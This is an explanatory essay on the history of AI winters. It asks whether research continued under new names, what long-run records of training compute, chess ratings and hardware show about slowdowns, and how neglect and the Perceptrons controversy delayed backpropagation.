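The renaming is easier to trace in companies. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that in the 1980s almost any program that automated a complicated process with written rules counted as an expert system. In the 1990s the industry sold the same idea as "business logic". A bank's rule might be "if the loan is above £50,000 and the customer is new, refer it to a manager", which has the same form as XCON's rules. Rule-based automation also became important in network security. The method survived the crash, but thousands of rules were no easier to maintain under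 a new name, so its survival is weak evidence of progress.

Other names could pick up the same stigma. The Pittsburgh Business Times reported in 2006 that some people thought the word "robotics" hurt a company's chances of funding, and The Economist reported in 2007 that the term "voice recognition" put investors off.

A new name is not a reliable sign of a winter, because researchers also changed names in good times. During the boom of the 1980s, people often promoted "expert systems" as a less controversial alternative to "artificial intelligence". In 1986 Rumelhart and colleagues called their two volumes on neural networks *Parallel Distributed Processing* because "connectionism" had a bad reputation, according to *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI. John McCarthy recalled in 1988 that he had coined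 "artificial intelligence" itself partly to escape the association with cybernetics, the older study of feedback and control in animals and machines.

### The Semantic Web

Symbolic research on the web is the best-documented case of AI continuing under another name. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, James Hendler and Ora Lassila proposed a "Semantic Web", in which pages would carry labels that programs could reason with. Suppose a clinic's page labels Dr Lee as a cardiologist, and a shared vocabulary records that every cardiologist is a doctor. A program looking for doctors can then find Dr Lee even if the page never uses the word "doctor". Software agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, would use such facts to arrange meetings or buy things.

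Pitkäranta and Hyvönen found that this research grew quickly in the years that their combined chart of AI's history shows as a winter, 1995 to 2010. They counted Google Scholar results for "software agents":

| Period | Results |
|---|---|
| 1985–1989 | 39 |
| 1990–1994 | 463 |
| 1995–1999 | 6,320 |
| 2000–2004 | 15,700 |
| 2005–2009 | 16,700 |

None of the 16 published charts they combined mentions software agents or the Semantic Web. The standard classification of computing research lists the Semantic Web under information systems, although its methods of logic and knowledge representation come from symbolic AI. Hendler and Lassila had both worked on those subjects before the Semantic Web. In a 2024 lecture, Lassila suggested that researchers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" because people viewed it negatively. The shared methods, the overlap in people and this plausible motive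 all suggest that some AI research continued under a new name.

The counts are rough. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen warn that Google Scholar includes duplicates and that its totals change over time. Their figures also do not quite agree. A separate count by year peaks at about 5,230 around 2005 and then falls only slightly, which implies well over 16,700 results for 2005 to 2009. The number of papers on every subject was growing too. Still, a 34-fold rise in ten years is too large for these problems to explain.

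The research had its own cycle of hype. In a 1996 survey, the agent researcher Hyacinth Nwana warned that companies which ignored agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri". By 1999 Nwana and a colleague had conceded that expectations were too high. The agents that Berners-Lee and his colleagues imagined did not arrive in that form, although similar databases of linked facts now support Google's search results. People kept working on symbolic AI during the winter, but the growth in papers does not show how much their programs improved.

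### Fields that had never been AI

Renaming cannot explain the history of pattern recognition, the study of how machines sort images, sounds and other signals into categories. *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2020) traces the field to engineers of the 1950s. In 1955 Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen tried to make a computer tell printed As from Os, including shapes they had not anticipated. They looked for measurements of the image that separated the labelled examples, rather than trying to define what makes an A.

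At the same conference session, Allen Newell, one of the founders of symbolic AI, discussed chess, which requires planning and choosing among many possible moves. The two groups had different training as well as different problems. Selfridge and Dinneen came from electrical engineering and described the world in continuous quantities. By the 1960s, researchers in pattern recognition wanted their own conferences, jobs and funding.

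In *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, Mendon-Plasek (2023) finds that researchers were increasingly using the term "machine learning" by 1953, two years before McCarthy and others introduced "artificial intelligence" in a funding proposal. "Machine learning" therefore cannot have started as a euphemism for AI, though some people may have used it as one later.

The fields overlapped from the beginning. Haigh's list of early AI textbooks includes a 1973 book on pattern recognition by Richard Duda and Peter Hart, and Geoffrey Hinton studied AI at Edinburgh. But the separation lasted into the 1990s, when the neural network specialists at Manchester University had backgrounds in electrical engineering and physics. IBM's speech group had not called its work AI in the first place.

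### How the name moved

Haigh treats "artificial intelligence" as a brand whose owners changed what it covered. The 1955 proposal listed "neuron nets" among its topics. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network called the Perceptron, was at first as prominent as the men now remembered as AI's founders. Newell and his colleague Herbert Simon then made the idea that the mind processes symbols central to the field. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a Perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights could recognise only a limited range of patterns.

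Textbooks entrenched the narrower definition. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that he found seven AI textbooks from 1971 to 1977, and that all eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. The most widely used, by Patrick Winston of MIT, never mentioned neural networks, even though Winston specialised in machine learning and computer vision. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook dismissed them in two sentences.

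Researchers who used neural networks usually presented their work as machine learning, and later as deep learning or big data. One reason was the stigma attached to AI, and another was that the AI societies were full of people who preferred symbolic methods. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who chaired the main European AI conference, invited machine-learning specialists to help select its papers, but few were interested. If they had been AI researchers working under another name, more of them might have welcomed the invitation. The term "AI" has only recently come to mean mainly neural networks and the systems built from them, so the field that boomed after 2012 is largely different from the one that crashed around 1990.

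### Counting words

Haigh found that "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common in 2010 as at its peak. The figures come from Google's Ngram Viewer, which calculates a phrase's share of the text in digitised books each year. Mentions of "artificial intelligence" grew steadily in the 1970s and shot up in the 1980s. "Expert systems" was just as common when it peaked late in that decade. Both phrases fell sharply in the 1990s, but "expert systems" fell faster.

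These figures are good evidence that authors lost interest in the term, but much weaker evidence about research. The viewer reports a phrase's share of all phrases, which can fall while the number of mentions rises. For example, if a phrase fell from nine per million phrases in 1988 to three per million in 2010, but publishers produced four times as much text in 2010, the number of mentions would have risen by a third. The counts are also based on books in English, and Haigh cautions that they may not reflect experience outside the United States and Britain.

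They also don't follow capability. In 2009, when the phrase was still becoming less common, Hinton began a summer project on speech recognition at Microsoft. Within months, he and two graduate students had matched a system the company had worked on for more than a decade.

### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop calling a technique AI once it works and is familiar. McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb the successes and AI researchers are left with the unsolved problems. A popular version, credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, is that "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet".

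Reading printed text was once a central problem of AI. Once software could do it reliably, people came to think of it as ordinary engineering. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said the computer had relied on brute force. In both cases, users and critics stopped applying the AI label to a finished product, so researchers did not have to hide anything.

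Some philosophers agree with the critics that such programs lack something essential to intelligence. Even if they are right, a machine that read cheques in 1996 was an advance on the machines of 1989. But the AI effect occurs in booms as well as winters, so it is not evidence that research held up especially well after a funding cut.

### Making the claim testable

No evidence could refute the claim that AI never stopped if any later success may count as AI under another name. Someone who holds this view can wait to see which methods succeed and then include them. If neural networks had failed and the Semantic Web had flourished, they could have pointed to the Semantic Web instead. To test the claim, we have to decide beforehand which people, projects or methods count.

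One could list everyone who presented a paper at the main AI conference in 1986 and check what they were publishing ten years later. If most were still working on the same problems in new terms, they had renamed their research. If most had left or changed subject, the field had lost that work. Following people is not enough by itself, though, because a researcher can stay in AI after work on a project stops. Peter Hart, for example, worked on SRI's robot until the money ran out, then became known for an expert system for geology.

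Sorting grants by method instead of title would help test whether AI research continued under other names. For example, a 1985 grant for "an expert system to diagnose engine faults" and a 1993 grant for "decision support in engine maintenance" might pay the same team to write the same kind of rules. The renaming claim would pass this test if total spending on rule-based methods held steady while spending labelled "AI" fell, and fail if both fell together.

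Citations can show whether later researchers built on earlier AI. Cardon and colleagues searched Web of Science, a database of research publications, for technical terms as well as for the AI label. Readers can also use their totals from February 2018 to calculate how many publications must have left the label out.

| Subject | Examples of search terms | Publications | Share without "artificial intelligence" |
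|---|---|---|---|
| AI by name | "artificial intelligence" | 27,656 | None |
| Symbolic AI | "expert system", "Prolog", "theorem prover" | 65,522 | At least 58% |
| Neural networks | "perceptron", "deep learning", "Boltzmann machine" | 106,278 | At least 74% |

Even if all 27,656 publications that used the phrase were about neural networks, another 78,622 on neural networks did not use it. But most publications on symbolic AI didn't use it either, and nobody doubts that symbolic AI was AI. Specialists often name only their own technique, so a missing label is weak evidence that they were avoiding it. The searches also caught some unrelated work, because "minimax", one of the search terms for symbolic AI, is common in statistics.

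Cardon and colleagues then mapped the 100 authors cited most often in publications that mention AI, linking those who often appeared in the same reference lists. The map split into two communities, one including McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon and the other including Hinton, LeCun and Rumelhart. If neural networks had been symbolic AI under a new name, the two groups should have been much more mixed. The split supports Haigh's view that the name "AI" passed from one research tradition to another.

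Judged by citations, symbolic work was more influential from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, and neural networks were from the mid-1990s. This may not reflect steady progress through the winter, because the chart appears to date each work by its publication. A paper that few people noticed in 1998 could owe its influence to articles written in 2017.

According to Cardon and colleagues, institutional support for neural networks was very rare from 1995 to 2007. A computer vision researcher told them that the specialists "went through a colossal winter" and that only five laboratories in the world could get the networks to work. The small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio depended on the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research. Their history draws on interviews with three French researchers who took part in the revival and may exaggerate the earlier hostility. Work on LSTM networks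 had other supporters in Europe.

Even so, their account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the research simply continued as machine learning. Machine learning was doing well, but most of its researchers preferred support vector machines and rejected neural networks. In 2007, NIPS, a conference founded twenty years earlier for research on neural networks, rejected papers from the group. Its members took participants to a Vancouver hotel for a separate meeting.

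## Do long-run measurements show a slowdown during the winters?

Three long records span the winters: the training compute of machine-learning systems, the ratings of chess programs, and the speed of the computers that AI researchers used. None of them slows down when funding fell. But the early figures for training compute are too sparse to reveal a pause of a few years, and chess programs had their own sponsors.

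### Training compute since the 1950s

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, estimated the training compute of 123 important systems from 1952 to 2022. Where a system's paper did not give the number of operations, the researchers calculated it from the system's design or from the hardware and training time. They fitted trend lines on a scale where each step up means ten times as much compute, so steady doubling appears as a straight line.

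Before 2010, training compute doubled about every 20 months, roughly in step with improvements in computer chips. After 2010, it doubled about every six months. Sevilla and colleagues fit a single trend line to the period from 1952 to 2009 and mention no dip. But only 19 of their systems date from those years, about one every three years, and the true doubling time could be from 17 to 29 months.

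The research group Epoch AI has since expanded the dataset to more than 3,500 models. Its *Data on AI Models* puts growth in training compute since 2010 at 4.4-fold a year, still a doubling about every six months, and attributes most of it to higher spending. In the expanded dataset, growth in the earlier decades looks much less regular than a straight line. The table shows some of the systems in the dataset that set records for training compute.

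| Year | System | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Rosenblatt's Perceptron | 720 million |
| 1987 | NetTalk, which learned to pronounce English text | 28 billion |
| 1989 | A Bell Labs network for reading postcodes | 1.5 trillion |
| 1992 | TD-Gammon | 18 trillion |
| 1997 | LSTM | 32 trillion |
| 2000 | A neural language model from the University of Montreal | 6,300 trillion |

No system on the list passed the 1960 compute record for 27 years. Even the backpropagation experiments of 1986 used slightly less compute than the Perceptron had. This standstill spans the funding cuts of the 1970s, but also the well-funded 1960s and the boom of the early 1980s.

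The record then rose about 640-fold between 1987 and 1992, while the expert-system market was collapsing. From NetTalk to the Montreal model it doubled about every nine months, more than twice as fast as the average Sevilla and colleagues found for the years before 2010. Neural networks could grow this quickly during a winter because the experiments were still small. A computer performing a million operations a second could have trained NetTalk in about eight hours.

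### Chess ratings

Chess gives a better measure of capability because the task stayed the same. The Elo system rates players by their results against one another, and a player rated 200 above an opponent should score about 76% of the available points. The ratings below are approximate.

| Date | Event | Rating of the best programs |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s | MIT's MacHack beats club players | 1,500 |
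| About 1980 | Programs can occasionally beat a master | 2,000 |
| 1988 | HiTech and Deep Thought, both from Carnegie Mellon, beat grandmasters | 2,500 |
| 1997 | Deep Blue beats Kasparov | Over 2,700 |

MacHack also beat Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI, according to a history of computer chess in Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine. In 1968 the international master David Levy bet John McCarthy and Allen Newell $1,000 that no computer would defeat him within ten years. *Chess and Informatics* recounts that Levy won the bet in 1978, by 4.5 points to 1.5, but lost one game, the first any master had lost to a computer. In 1981 Cray Blitz became the first program to earn a master's rating.

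The ratings rose by about 500 points in each of the first two decades, so chess programs improved about as fast through the cuts of the 1970s as through the boom of the 1980s. The figure of 2,700 in the last row, from Moravec's chart *Agony to ecstasy* (1998), is probably too low, so the table probably exaggerates the slowdown in the 1990s. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5 when his rating was above 2,800, which implies a rating of about 2,850, though six games are too few to establish one. The ratings list of a Swedish association that regularly tests chess programs is better evidence. The top rating on that list rose fairly smoothly, by about 50 points a year, from 1985 to 2007.

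### How much came from software?

A chess program can improve through better software or a faster computer. This matters for the winters because AI budgets paid for much of the software, while the computer industry made faster chips for all its customers. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Katja Grace (2013) estimated the two contributions, where she could, by subtracting the likely effect of hardware from the total improvement.

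| Task | Rate of progress | Contribution of software |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 50 rating points a year for four decades | About half, with wide uncertainty |
| Go | One handicap stone a year for three decades | About half |
| Logic problems | 5–15% a year in competitions from 2007 to 2011 | Most of it |
| Factoring large numbers | From about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Varied | About half |
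| Optimisation, such as production planning | Speed roughly doubled each year from 1991 to 2007 | All of it, on fixed hardware |
| Speech, translation and vision | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Overall, Grace found that gains from software were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so software contributed between a third and a half of the total. Her figures stop in 2013, and AI Impacts cautions that machine learning has since sped up. But the split has not changed much. Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of a decade's improvement in language models came from making them larger, which leaves about a third for everything else.

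Few of these series help show whether progress slowed during the winters. The logic competitions began too late, and factoring, physics and optimisation had customers outside AI. Go is more useful. In the 1990s the best programs played an annual challenge against strong young players, starting with extra stones on the board to make the game even. The number of extra stones they needed fell by a little under one a year on average, but it dropped from 17 to 13 in one year and did not fall at all over one three-year stretch. Three years without improvement in such a series can therefore be ordinary noise.

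Older results for logic problems suggest very fast progress in the middle of the second winter. One problem took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996. But the researcher João Marques-Silva chose these results to show how fast the field had moved, and Grace could not tell what hardware he had used.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, attribute more of the progress to hardware. They studied chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that ratings rose by 37.6 points a year while computing power grew by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. Differences in computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, leaving 12% for software and everything else.

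That split probably understates software. Programs and computers improved together over the six decades, so some of the gains from better programs will be attributed to hardware in a statistical comparison. Thompson and colleagues themselves mention an experiment in which a modern chess program running on a single desktop computer from 1994 would have matched Kasparov, three years before Deep Blue did so with a supercomputer. Grace's estimate of about half fits that result better, although she calls the evidence very noisy.

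### Moravec's freeze

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) argues that AI "marked time" for thirty years because it lacked computing power. He writes that general computing power grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but that a typical AI program had about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) throughout.

He attributes this to the machines that AI laboratories bought. In the 1960s a computer of roughly that speed cost a few million dollars. Laboratories used PDP-10s, which provided just under 1 MIPS, for almost all of the 1970s. In the early 1980s many groups bought a VAX for $100,000, and a few years later individual researchers got workstations of about the same speed for $10,000. By 1990 a basic personal computer with that speed cost $1,000. Prices could hardly fall further, so researchers began to get faster machines. Their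 computing power reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

In his chart *The big freeze* (1998), Moravec attributes the standstill partly to falling funding and partly to habit, because McCarthy and others had taught their students that faster machines were unnecessary. But by his own account, more money did not end the standstill. When funding improved in the early 1980s, there were also more research groups, and they used the money to buy more computers of the same speed. The standstill ended in the 1990s, when AI funding was low.

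Chess was the main visible exception. IBM, Control Data, AT&T, Cray and Intel sponsored chess programs at various times, and Moravec says the winning programs brought millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. Because the chess sponsors stayed, chess is a poor test of what happens when sponsors lose interest in AI. IBM's speech researchers, who had mainframes, were another exception.

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether Moravec meant the typical researcher's computer or the fastest one available to any AI researcher. The claim looked doubtful if he meant the fastest, since some laboratories had Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990. Moravec replied that these machines were hard to program and that AI laboratories hardly used them. He said his robot program had never run at more than about 40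 MIPS on one with 4,096 processors, only twice the speed of the computer on his desk.

Hanson also doubted that a lack of computing power held back most of AI. Many researchers had deliberately avoided vision and speech because those fields needed so much computing, and had chosen problems where the difficulty was supplying enough knowledge. XCON is evidence for his view, because its engineers struggled to keep thousands of rules consistent, and a faster computer would not have solved that problem. Moravec thought these researchers had chosen the wrong approach to intelligence, but that does not refute Hanson's explanation of why their programs improved slowly. AI programs could therefore still have improved while computing power was frozen.

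### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts seem to conflict. Doubling every 20 months for thirty years would multiply training compute about 260,000-fold, yet Moravec says programs ran on computers of the same speed throughout.

The two measurements differ partly because Moravec counts operations per second, while Sevilla and colleagues count all the operations in a training run. At a million operations a second, the Perceptron's 720 million operations would take 12 minutes, and the 1.5 trillion of the 1989 postcode network would take 17 days. Training compute could therefore grow about 2,000-fold on machines of the same speed if researchers ran them for longer. Long runs were hard on a computer shared by a whole laboratory, but much easier on a researcher's own workstation. TD-Gammon would have needed about seven months at a million operations a second, so it probably depended on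 the faster computers that arrived after 1990.

Growth in compute was uneven. Between 1960 and 1989 the compute record in Epoch AI's list rose about 2,000-fold, far less than the 20-month trend implies, and it caught up in the 1990s. A straight line through a few systems from the 1950s and a few from the 2000s can fit reasonably well even if compute did not grow for much of the time between them. Both accounts can be true if the 20-month figure is a long-run average and not a description of each decade.

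### Would a five-year pause be visible?

Suppose training compute doubles every 20 months, stops growing for five years because of a winter, and then resumes growing at its old rate. Five years is 60 months, or three doublings, so every later system would have an eighth of the compute it would otherwise have had.

| Length of the freeze | Missing growth |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.3-fold |
| 5 years | 8-fold |
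| 10 years | 64-fold |
| 20 years | About 4,000-fold |
| 30 years | About 260,000-fold |

An eightfold gap is small compared with the differences between systems from the same year. In 1960 the Perceptron used more than 100,000 times as much compute as ADALINE, another early neural network. In 1994 the largest system on Epoch AI's list used over 200,000 times as much as the smallest. The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI considers its best ones accurate to within a factor of three and its weakest to within a factor of 30.

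The measured growth rate can depend heavily on the starting point. Training compute did not grow between the Perceptron of 1960 and the backpropagation experiments of 1986, but it doubled every 19 months between ADALINE and the same experiments, almost exactly matching the long-run trend.

A pause would barely change the slope of the line either. If compute doubled every 19.4 months except during five of the 57 years, when it did not grow, the average doubling time would be 21.3 months, which is what Sevilla and colleagues report. Their range of 17 to 29 months includes both figures.

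Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line to the 19 early systems that accounts for 77% of the variation. If those systems were evenly spaced in time, a typical one would lie a factor of about 30 above or below the line. With that much scatter, by a rough calculation, it would take about 180 systems to distinguish an eightfold drop in the middle of the period from chance by the usual statistical standard.

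Data are scarcest for the years that matter most to this question. Epoch AI's list has only one compute estimate for a system from between late 1966 and early 1980, but 16 for 1987 to 1993. The one system is the Cognitron, a Japanese neural network from 1975.

### Systems chosen with hindsight

These lists consist of systems that people later judged important, a problem that more data would not solve. To enter Sevilla and colleagues' dataset, a system had to learn from data, improve on earlier results, and have some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations or a place in the field's history.

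The list excludes XCON and the other expert systems, which were most of what was lost in the second winter. It follows the neural networks and other learning methods that later succeeded, so a steady rise in it is weak evidence about symbolic AI.

Cancelled projects also don't appear on the chart. If a winter ended half the projects in a field and the other half carried on as before, the trend in training compute would look the same. The number of systems would fall, though, and the list does show a drop from ten in the 1960s to two in the 1970s, followed by 20 in the 1980s and 34 in the 1990s.

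The dip in the 1970s may partly reflect omissions from the list. Sevilla and colleagues note that little-cited papers from many decades ago are harder to find than recent ones, and the list lacks IBM's speech recognisers of the 1970s. Still, the fall from ten to two fits a decade in which few researchers worked on neural networks. The list shows no similar dip during the second winter.

### What the missing dip rules out

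The training-compute record cannot rule out even a ten-year halt in the 1970s. It is more informative about the second winter because recorded training compute rose 640-fold in five years, which is hard to reconcile with a general halt in neural-network research. The record does not show how much faster the research would have progressed with more money.

Chess ratings are precise enough to show whether progress stopped completely. At 50 points a year, five years without progress would leave a gap of 250 points. Ratings can jump for artificial reasons, as in 2008, when the Swedish association moved to faster computers and the average program gained 120 points. But a gap of 250 points would still stand out, and there isn't one between the late 1960s and 1997.

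A halt in software progress alone would be much harder to see. If faster computers supplied half of the progress, chess programs would have kept gaining 25 points a year without any improvement to the software. After five years, they would be only 125 points below the earlier trend, a gap about the size of the jump in 2008.

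## How much time did the winters cost?

Progress can continue through a winter but come later than it would have with steady support. Neural networks are the best case for estimating the delay, because researchers described many of the ideas behind them decades before they became useful. Neglect may have delayed backpropagation by as much as 12 years. It probably delayed the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition by less than five years, because that breakthrough also needed faster chips and large collections of photographs.

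The neglect of neural networks only partly overlapped with the AI winters. American support for them fell in the 1960s, while symbolic AI was growing, and recovered in the late 1980s, just as the expert-system market collapsed. Some of the lost time therefore resulted from choosing one kind of AI over another, rather than from a fall in funding for the whole field.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

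In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of the kind of network Frank Rosenblatt had built. People remember it mainly for exclusive-or, a function of two inputs that is on when exactly one of them is on. A single unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and switches on if the total is greater than a threshold t. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to meet four conditions:

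| First input | Second input | Required output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Off | 0 ≤ t |
| 1 | 0 | On | w₁ > t |
| 0 | 1 | On | w₂ > t |
| 1 | 1 | Off | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t |

Adding the middle two conditions shows that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of training can find them. *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, which gives a version of this proof, adds that a single unit can get at most three of the four cases right.

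One extra unit solves the problem. It receives both inputs with weights of 1, switches on only when their total is above 1.5, and sends its signal to the output unit with a weight of −2. The output unit also receives both inputs directly, with weights of 1, and switches on when its total is above 0.5. With one input on, the output unit's total is 1 and it switches on. With both on, its total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it stays off.

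Rosenblatt's Perceptron had a layer of fixed detectors between its image sensor and its adjustable weights, and each detector could respond to a combination of points. Minsky and Papert also worked out how many points the detectors would have to cover for different tasks. They proved that telling whether the number of dark points in an image is odd or even requires at least one detector connected to every point. Rosenblatt's machine had 400 points and at most 40 connections per detector, so it could not do this.

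Another task was to tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose each detector covers only a small circle, and a long figure is in two pieces. A change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes separates them again, which is the exclusive-or problem on a larger scale. The Perceptron's total must rise past the threshold after either change. No detector covers both ends, so the two rises add up when both ends change, and the machine wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece.

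These results apply to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension to more layers was sterile, and they called testing that judgement an important research problem.

### How much damage did the book do?

Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, drew on interviews with many of the people involved and found that the main American groups were in trouble years before the book that many histories blame for ending neural network research. In a 1961 review, J. K. Hawkins had already used exclusive-or to explain the limits of a single layer. Researchers also knew that extra layers would solve the problem but had no reliable way to train them.

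Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford looked for a way to train neural networks with more than one adaptive layer. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and by the mid-1960s he was turning to signal processing for antennas and telephone systems. The Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks in 1966, when funding for its Minos machine ran out, and its researchers moved into robotics.

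Rosenblatt continued with little money. His main sponsor, and perhaps his only one, was the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, recalled that it had $40,000 or $50,000 to offer, while DARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book came out, because Rosenblatt was not promising practical results. Another official, Marshall Yovits, said that Rosenblatt's part in a peace movement during the Korean War kept him from ever getting a security clearance.

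Richard O'Brien, Rosenblatt's colleague at Cornell, remembered much larger grants, of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and blamed the Mansfield Amendment for their loss. O'Brien and Denicoff were not neutral witnesses, since O'Brien was speaking at a tribute after Rosenblatt's death in 1971 and Denicoff was defending his own agency's decisions. But neither blamed the book for the lost funding.

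Minsky and Papert gave the book more credit. Minsky said in 1981 that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared by 1969 and that the book "put a stop to those". Papert later told the story as a fairy tale (in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*) in which symbolic AI wants DARPA's money for herself, and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen who set out to kill her sister, neural networks. His account is more believable because it reflects badly on him, but both men had reason to exaggerate their book's influence. Minsky's claim that ten years then passed without another significant paper is wrong. Olazaran names 12 researchers who worked on neural networks in the 1970s, most of them in Europe or Japan.

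In a later journal article, Olazaran argues that people read the book as a verdict on all neural networks because symbolic AI had become the established approach, with its own resources and authority. This is plausible, since the proofs did not cover networks with more layers. But Olazaran treats the outcome of any scientific controversy as social, and so gives too little weight to Widrow's failure. The lack of a training method was a real obstacle. The book probably deepened and prolonged a decline that had begun for other reasons.

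*A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) gives the more familiar account, in which funding cuts slowed AI until the 1980s. It attributes the cuts to the ALPAC and Lighthill reports, which it describes as aimed mostly at neural networks. But ALPAC reviewed machine translation, and Lighthill approved of computer models of the brain, so the paper's account is poor evidence of what delayed neural networks.

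### Backpropagation before 1986

The training method that Widrow needed already existed, or soon would, in other fields.

| Year | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Frank Rosenblatt | Suggested sending errors back through a network, but had no reliable rule for it |
| 1969 | Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho | Published a similar calculation for control engineering |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Used the method to study rounding errors in computer calculations |
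| 1974 | Paul Werbos | Used it to fit political forecasting models |
| 1985 | David Parker and Yann LeCun | Separately published versions for neural networks |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | Made it popular |

In *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, Griewank (2012) reports that Linnainmaa said the idea came to him one sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park. Linnainmaa described it in an unpublished master's thesis in Finnish. The online history *backstory of backpropagation* concludes that he has "priority but no paternity", because his work did not influence neural networks.

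Rosenblatt and Widrow missed backpropagation partly because their units were either fully on or fully off. A small change in a weight usually leaves such a unit's output unchanged, so backpropagation has no slope to follow. Replacing the sudden step with an S-shaped curve removes the obstacle. Widrow later said that the use of on-off units was largely why early researchers had not thought of backpropagation.

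Werbos came closest to introducing backpropagation a decade early. He told Olazaran that his Harvard thesis committee doubted his work and told him to consult someone reputable, so he took it to Minsky in 1970 or 1971. In Mind Matters' *Paul Werbos* (2021), he recalls Minsky insisting that everybody knew the brain worked in ones and zeros. Werbos says he offered to show Minsky textbook recordings of real neurons, but Minsky was not interested. In another interview, Mind Matters' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021), he says the committee told him to write his thesis on the small part of his proposal that they could understand.

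Werbos wrote a clearer paper in 1972 about training networks with several layers. He says a Harvard scientist agreed that the method would work but thought it too slight for a doctorate. His 1974 thesis applied the method to models of nationalism instead. In 1981 he proposed a neural network project to Charles Smith, a mathematician at MIT, who said Werbos was the wrong person for it because he was a civil servant. Smith then moved to the foundation that helped pay for Rumelhart's group. Werbos believes his idea reached the group by word of mouth, but Rumelhart firmly denied having heard of Werbos.

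Werbos has an obvious interest in this story, and most of it rests on his memory. In *Generalization of Backpropagation with Application to a Recurrent Gas Market Model*, Werbos (1988) was still trying to establish that his version dated from 1974. But Minsky confirmed part of the story. While answering a question about funding, he mentioned that someone had thought of backpropagation early, and he agreed at once when Olazaran suggested Werbos. Minsky had considered the idea impractical because training took so many repetitions and could get stuck on a poor solution. He added that the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive.

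Papert disagreed about the computers. He told Olazaran that anybody could have done the 1986 experiments in the 1960s without much funding. He was belittling the experiments when he said this, but records of training compute support him, because the experiments used slightly less computation than Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1960. Slow computers therefore do not explain the 12 years between Werbos's thesis and the 1986 paper. Lack of interest explains the gap better, although a larger field might still have taken several years to recognise what Werbos had found.

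### Support after 1986

Neural networks then became fashionable. The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reported that courses were turning students away and that a study for DARPA had suggested spending more than $400 million on the field over eight years. That is about $50 million a year, nearly two-thirds of what DARPA spent on all AI in 1984. Although this was only a suggestion, it shows that neural networks did not immediately share the bad reputation of expert systems.

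The lean years that Cardon and colleagues describe, from 1995 to 2007, came later. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that Hinton left Carnegie Mellon for Toronto soon after 1986, partly because he opposed American computer scientists' work on President Reagan's missile defence programme. The winter had not driven him to Canada, where the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported his small group. But with so few laboratories still working on neural networks, losing Canadian support could have lengthened the delay.

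### Hardware and data

Another explanation is that neural networks had to wait for better computers, whatever their funding. Sara Hooker named this argument in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*. She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. For example, a reader of the essay *the perceptron controversy* commented that early computers saved expensive silicon by using one small processor for everything, while a neural network built in hardware needs many units and connections at once.

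MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that hardware efficiency has been the main limit on AI over the past 70 years. It estimates that training a model like Anthropic's Claude Opus would have cost about $12 billion on the best supercomputer of 2012, against $105 million today. On the ENIAC computer of 1946, it would have cost 70 million times the world's present annual output. Nearly all the improvement came before 2012, and the computer industry produced it mainly for customers outside AI, so on this view more money for AI would have changed little.

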